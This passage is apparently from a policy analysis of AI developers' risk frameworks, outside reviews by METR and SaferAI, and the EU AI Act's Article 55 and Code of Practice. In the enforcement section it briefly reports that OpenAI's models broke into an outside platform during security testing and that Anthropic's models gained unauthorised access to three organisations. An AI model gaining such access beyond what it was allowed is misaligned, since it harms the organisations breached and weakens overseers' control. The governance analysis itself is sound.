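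METR had much more access for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows the drawback of that access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

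Each of these reviews covers one danger that Anthropic had chosen to report on. They can show whether the company analysed misalignment or automated research properly, but not whether it was right to leave out other dangers, such as manipulation.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a broader approach. It is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examines the companies' conduct as well as their documents, but again covers only one kind of risk.

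### Disagreements and replies

Reviewers disagree most visibly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gave them almost equal overall scores, at 20% and 21% respectively. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's safety index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI attributes the difference to scope, since the other two also count work such as safety research and model cards. Meta does better against Google DeepMind when reviewers consider only how firm the companies' written commitments are.

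SaferAI and Anderson-Samways and colleagues distrust standards that measure a developer's risk against its competitors' risk. SaferAI worries about a race to the bottom, as Anthropic did in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker protections. Both points can be true, which is an argument for common rules.

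Anthropic has sometimes changed its analysis in response to reviewers. Bowman and colleagues reported that drafting the 2025 sabotage report and working with its reviewers had led the company to revise its threat models substantially. This is the clearest sign that outside review can affect how a developer models risks, although the account comes from the company itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised that change and the separate framework Anthropic had written to comply with the law, which he considered weaker than its main policy. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

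This answer is reasonable if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn with, since a rigid rule written too early may turn out to be wrong, but it is less satisfactory if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its commitments. SaferAI thinks current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. But it credited Anthropic with explaining its February change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened parts of their frameworks.

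## What changes when a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development without needing a regulator's approval. Like every developer with a frontier safety framework, it had written its own rules and could change them. Companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU now also have legal duties under the AI Act, which they cannot change. The Code is only one way to show that they are meeting those duties.

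### The law and the Code

Article 55 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these providers must:

- evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks
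- track, document and report serious incidents
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection

The second duty is the main legal basis for the Code's rules on identifying risks. It covers risks from developing a model, putting it on the market and using it. The Code adds the details that the duty leaves out, including the references to biological weapons and manipulation, the use of scenarios and a procedure to follow.

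A company cannot avoid Article 55 by declining to sign the Code or by releasing its model as open source. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the compute threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will reach it. The provider can then argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the duties end if the Commission agrees.

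Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard requested by the Commission. A provider that meets such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. Article 55 does not give Signatories that presumption. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) describes signing as creating one, which goes further than the Article's wording. The practical difference may be small, because the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

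The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the AI Act, but not separately for breaking the Code. To fine a Signatory that wrote no scenarios for loss of control, the Commission would presumably have to argue that the company had therefore failed to assess the risk as Article 55 requires.

### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission says its enforcement for Signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, which should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. Companies that don't sign must explain their own measures and why these are adequate. They must also report those measures to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Paul Weiss, another law firm, warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

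| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 55 | Article 55 |
| What it must show | That it follows the Code | That its own measures are adequate |
| The four specified risks | Must treat all four as identified | No express list, but must assess possible systemic risks |
| Scrutiny | Focused on adherence to the Code | Possibly more requests for information and access |
| Fines | Commission takes Code commitments into account | Same maximum |

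The Code probably influences even companies that reject it. A non-signatory has more freedom in how it looks for risks but less certainty that its method will satisfy the Commission. It could leave manipulation out of its assessment, for example, but it would need a good argument to persuade officials who know that the Code requires signatories to assess it.

### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026, it listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Eight of the 28 companies on an earlier version of the list, none of them a major model developer, no longer appear, and one new company has joined.

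These totals are a poor measure of how many companies go through the Code's risk identification process. The European Commission lets providers sign the Safety and Security chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk and don't plan to build one, and many companies on the list are small or specialised.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, because a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that subject, as PYMNTS explains. For risk identification, xAI has the same commitments as OpenAI or Anthropic.

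Meta refused to sign any of it. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

A company can refuse to sign the Code and still be good at threat modelling. Meta, which refused, scored highest for risk modelling in SaferAI's review. If it relied on its own framework to comply with Article 55, it would start with better scenarios than most Signatories had published, but it would still have to account for manipulation, which that framework did not name in December 2025.

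### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The Code uses one of three terms to specify how well a Signatory must do something, and the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines all three.

| Term | Definition | Where it matters for risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk | Scenarios; how widely and deeply to gather model-independent information |
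| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risks at a given time | One way of doing something "appropriately" |
| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates; the company's framework as a whole |

The lowest of these standards applies to the earliest steps. A Signatory's scenarios must be "appropriate", but the risk modelling that builds on them must be at least state of the art. The Code applies none of the three standards to the search for risks under Measure 2.1, and requires only that the Signatory follow a structured process with certain inputs.

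The first recital partly closes this gap by having Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. That exception should be hard to use for a risk such as loss of control, where even a very thorough assessment is unlikely to be conclusive.

### Do providers set their own standard?

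Best practice is what providers themselves accept, so their habits help to set the standard that regulators hold them to. Suppose ten companies have models with systemic risk, and all ten come to regard one scenario per risk as the best approach. That approach is then best practice, and an eleventh company could write one scenario per risk, point to the other ten and call its work appropriate. The argument gets stronger as more companies do this, even if nobody has checked whether one scenario is enough.

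The definitions limit this circularity in two ways. A method counts only if providers accept it as the *best* available, which excludes a shortcut that everyone uses but knows to be inferior. An appropriate method must also be suitable and necessary for its purpose. A single scenario about amateur hackers that leaves out attacks by professionals is a poor basis for assessing cyber offence, however many companies use it.

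"State of the art" is a stronger correction because it doesn't depend on what providers accept. It includes research and governance from outside the companies, so the risk models that SaferAI adapted from aviation and nuclear power could count. One company can also change the standard even if the others don't accept its method, as Anthropic may have done with its analysis of sabotage.

This correction also has limits. Developers do much of the research on how frontier models could cause harm, and they hold evidence that outsiders lack, so whatever the leading companies already do may count as the forefront. State-of-the-art modelling also does not help with a risk that a Signatory never identified. To demand a better search for risks, the AI Office would have to rely on the recital or on the requirement that a Signatory's whole framework be state of the art.

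The duty is partly circular when a Signatory looks for risks and writes scenarios, but much less so when it models and estimates those risks.

Martino Lena makes a broader version of this criticism. She argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms providers still partly define, and that a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little about its value judgements. One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to credit the model with one it lacks. She considers the choice defensible but thinks companies should have to identify such choices as judgements instead of presenting them as technical method.

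She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise, from risk identification to monitoring after release. Companies would explain what they decided at each point, and the AI Office would not prescribe the answer. For risk identification, one obvious entry would be the decision that a harm is not "specific to high-impact capabilities" and therefore isn't systemic. Officials could then see whether one company had rejected a risk that the others kept.

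The Commission can also make the vague terms more specific. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, is about Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report interprets the commitment from its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. It does not cover how to identify risks, but a report on Commitment 2 that used the same method could specify what makes a set of scenarios appropriate without relying on what AI companies already do.

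Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, if Signatories did not fully implement every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them to comply. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules.

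The European Commission can now demand documents and information, evaluate models and request corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the market. Under *Article 101* (European Commission), it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% would be only €3 million.

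The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include infringing the Act, giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, and refusing it access to a model for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

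Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Orrick reports that they need not retrain these models if that isn't feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. The Code also lets a model released before its publication serve as a "safe reference model" without having gone through the Code's process, if the Signatory knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This concession does little for companies releasing more capable models, because those models would rarely qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

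### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

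In an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, named four subjects of the safety questions: how companies protect models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. She did not mention how companies identify risks or build scenarios. The additional questions on Article 55 may still have covered both, since that article includes the duty to assess risk.

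The emphasis on security is understandable, because in July OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke into an outside platform during security testing, and Anthropic had reported that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Questions about monitoring also bear indirectly on risk identification, because Signatories must use what they learn after release when they next list risks.

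The incidents should have led to more risk identification even without a request. An incident involving a similar model can be a reason to repeat the full assessment, so a Signatory with models as capable as OpenAI's had reason to check whether its own scenarios included a model breaking out of a test.

Staffing may limit how closely the AI Office can check such work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit responsible, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Code's drafters wanted 100. Noticing that a Model Report has no description of risk identification takes much less specialist knowledge than noticing that the description omits an important risk.

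### How OpenAI describes its own compliance

Just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists four foundations of the company's governance: testing before release, system cards, a network of red teamers and its public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

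Before the Code existed, OpenAI already tested its models, used outside evaluators, wrote system cards and had a specification of how its models should behave. The Code requires model tests and outside evaluators, and its Model Reports cover much of what system cards do and include such a specification. This supports the view that much of the Code was familiar to the leading developers.

But none of the four is a procedure for finding new risks. Testers and red teamers may come across an unexpected danger, but a system card mainly covers dangers the company already tests for. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more relevant because it covers all four specified risks, although it has no tiers for manipulation yet.

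### Less freedom to revise

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 by publishing a new version. As a Signatory, it can no longer stop assessing harmful manipulation, or any of the other three specified risks, by revising its own framework.

Signatories can still change their frameworks without the AI Office's approval, but each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update internally. They must also review their framework at least once a year, record any cases in which they did not follow it, and give the reasons.

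A company still controls much of this. It can drop a risk it found through open-ended identification if a later assessment suggests that the risk isn't systemic. It can keep manipulation on the list but raise the level of ability at which stronger safeguards apply, if it can justify the new level. It can also revise its voluntary policy as freely as before.

The Code also affects promises to pause. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy but remains a Signatory. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the commitment.

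A legal duty may also make companies more cautious about what they write. A developer that falls short of the framework it gives the AI Office may face an investigation, not just the criticism it would risk by falling short of an ambitious voluntary policy. This could explain why Nathan Calvin found Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy.

### Does the Code go too far, or not far enough?

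Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta's complaint has some basis. The Code includes scenarios, six-monthly reports and a ban on retaliating against independent evaluators, none of which Article 55 mentions. Signing is also less voluntary than it appears, because companies that refuse may face closer scrutiny.

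The reply is that a code which only repeated Article 55 would not help anyone comply with it. A company that must assess "possible systemic risks" needs some method for finding them, and Meta can use a method other than the Code's if it can show that it is adequate. The objection is more persuasive against particular measures than against the Code as a whole, and it is fairly weak against scenarios, since Meta already publishes its own.

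Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act made the opposite complaint in March 2025, when they objected to a draft of the code that they thought narrowed the law. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) warns against using a code of practice to "reinterpret and narrow down a legal text" that legislators had agreed on. The lawmakers worried about providers whose models might help foreign governments to interfere in elections, contribute to discrimination or restrict freedom of information.

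The final Code partly addresses this narrowness by requiring signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. They must also consider the lawmakers' other concerns, but may conclude that none is a systemic risk. Some of the narrowness comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code's drafters could not change.

Industry's responsibility for any weakening is harder to establish. Others besides companies commented on the drafts, and the drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints without saying who had asked for what. Companies did get an option they had wanted, to sign only some chapters.

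The argument is likely to return when the EU develops a harmonised standard, which would give companies a presumption of conformity that the Code does not. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading AI companies are already pressing for industry-led safety standards. If the harmonised standard were based on these companies' practices, the circularity in "best practice" would matter more than it does under the Code.
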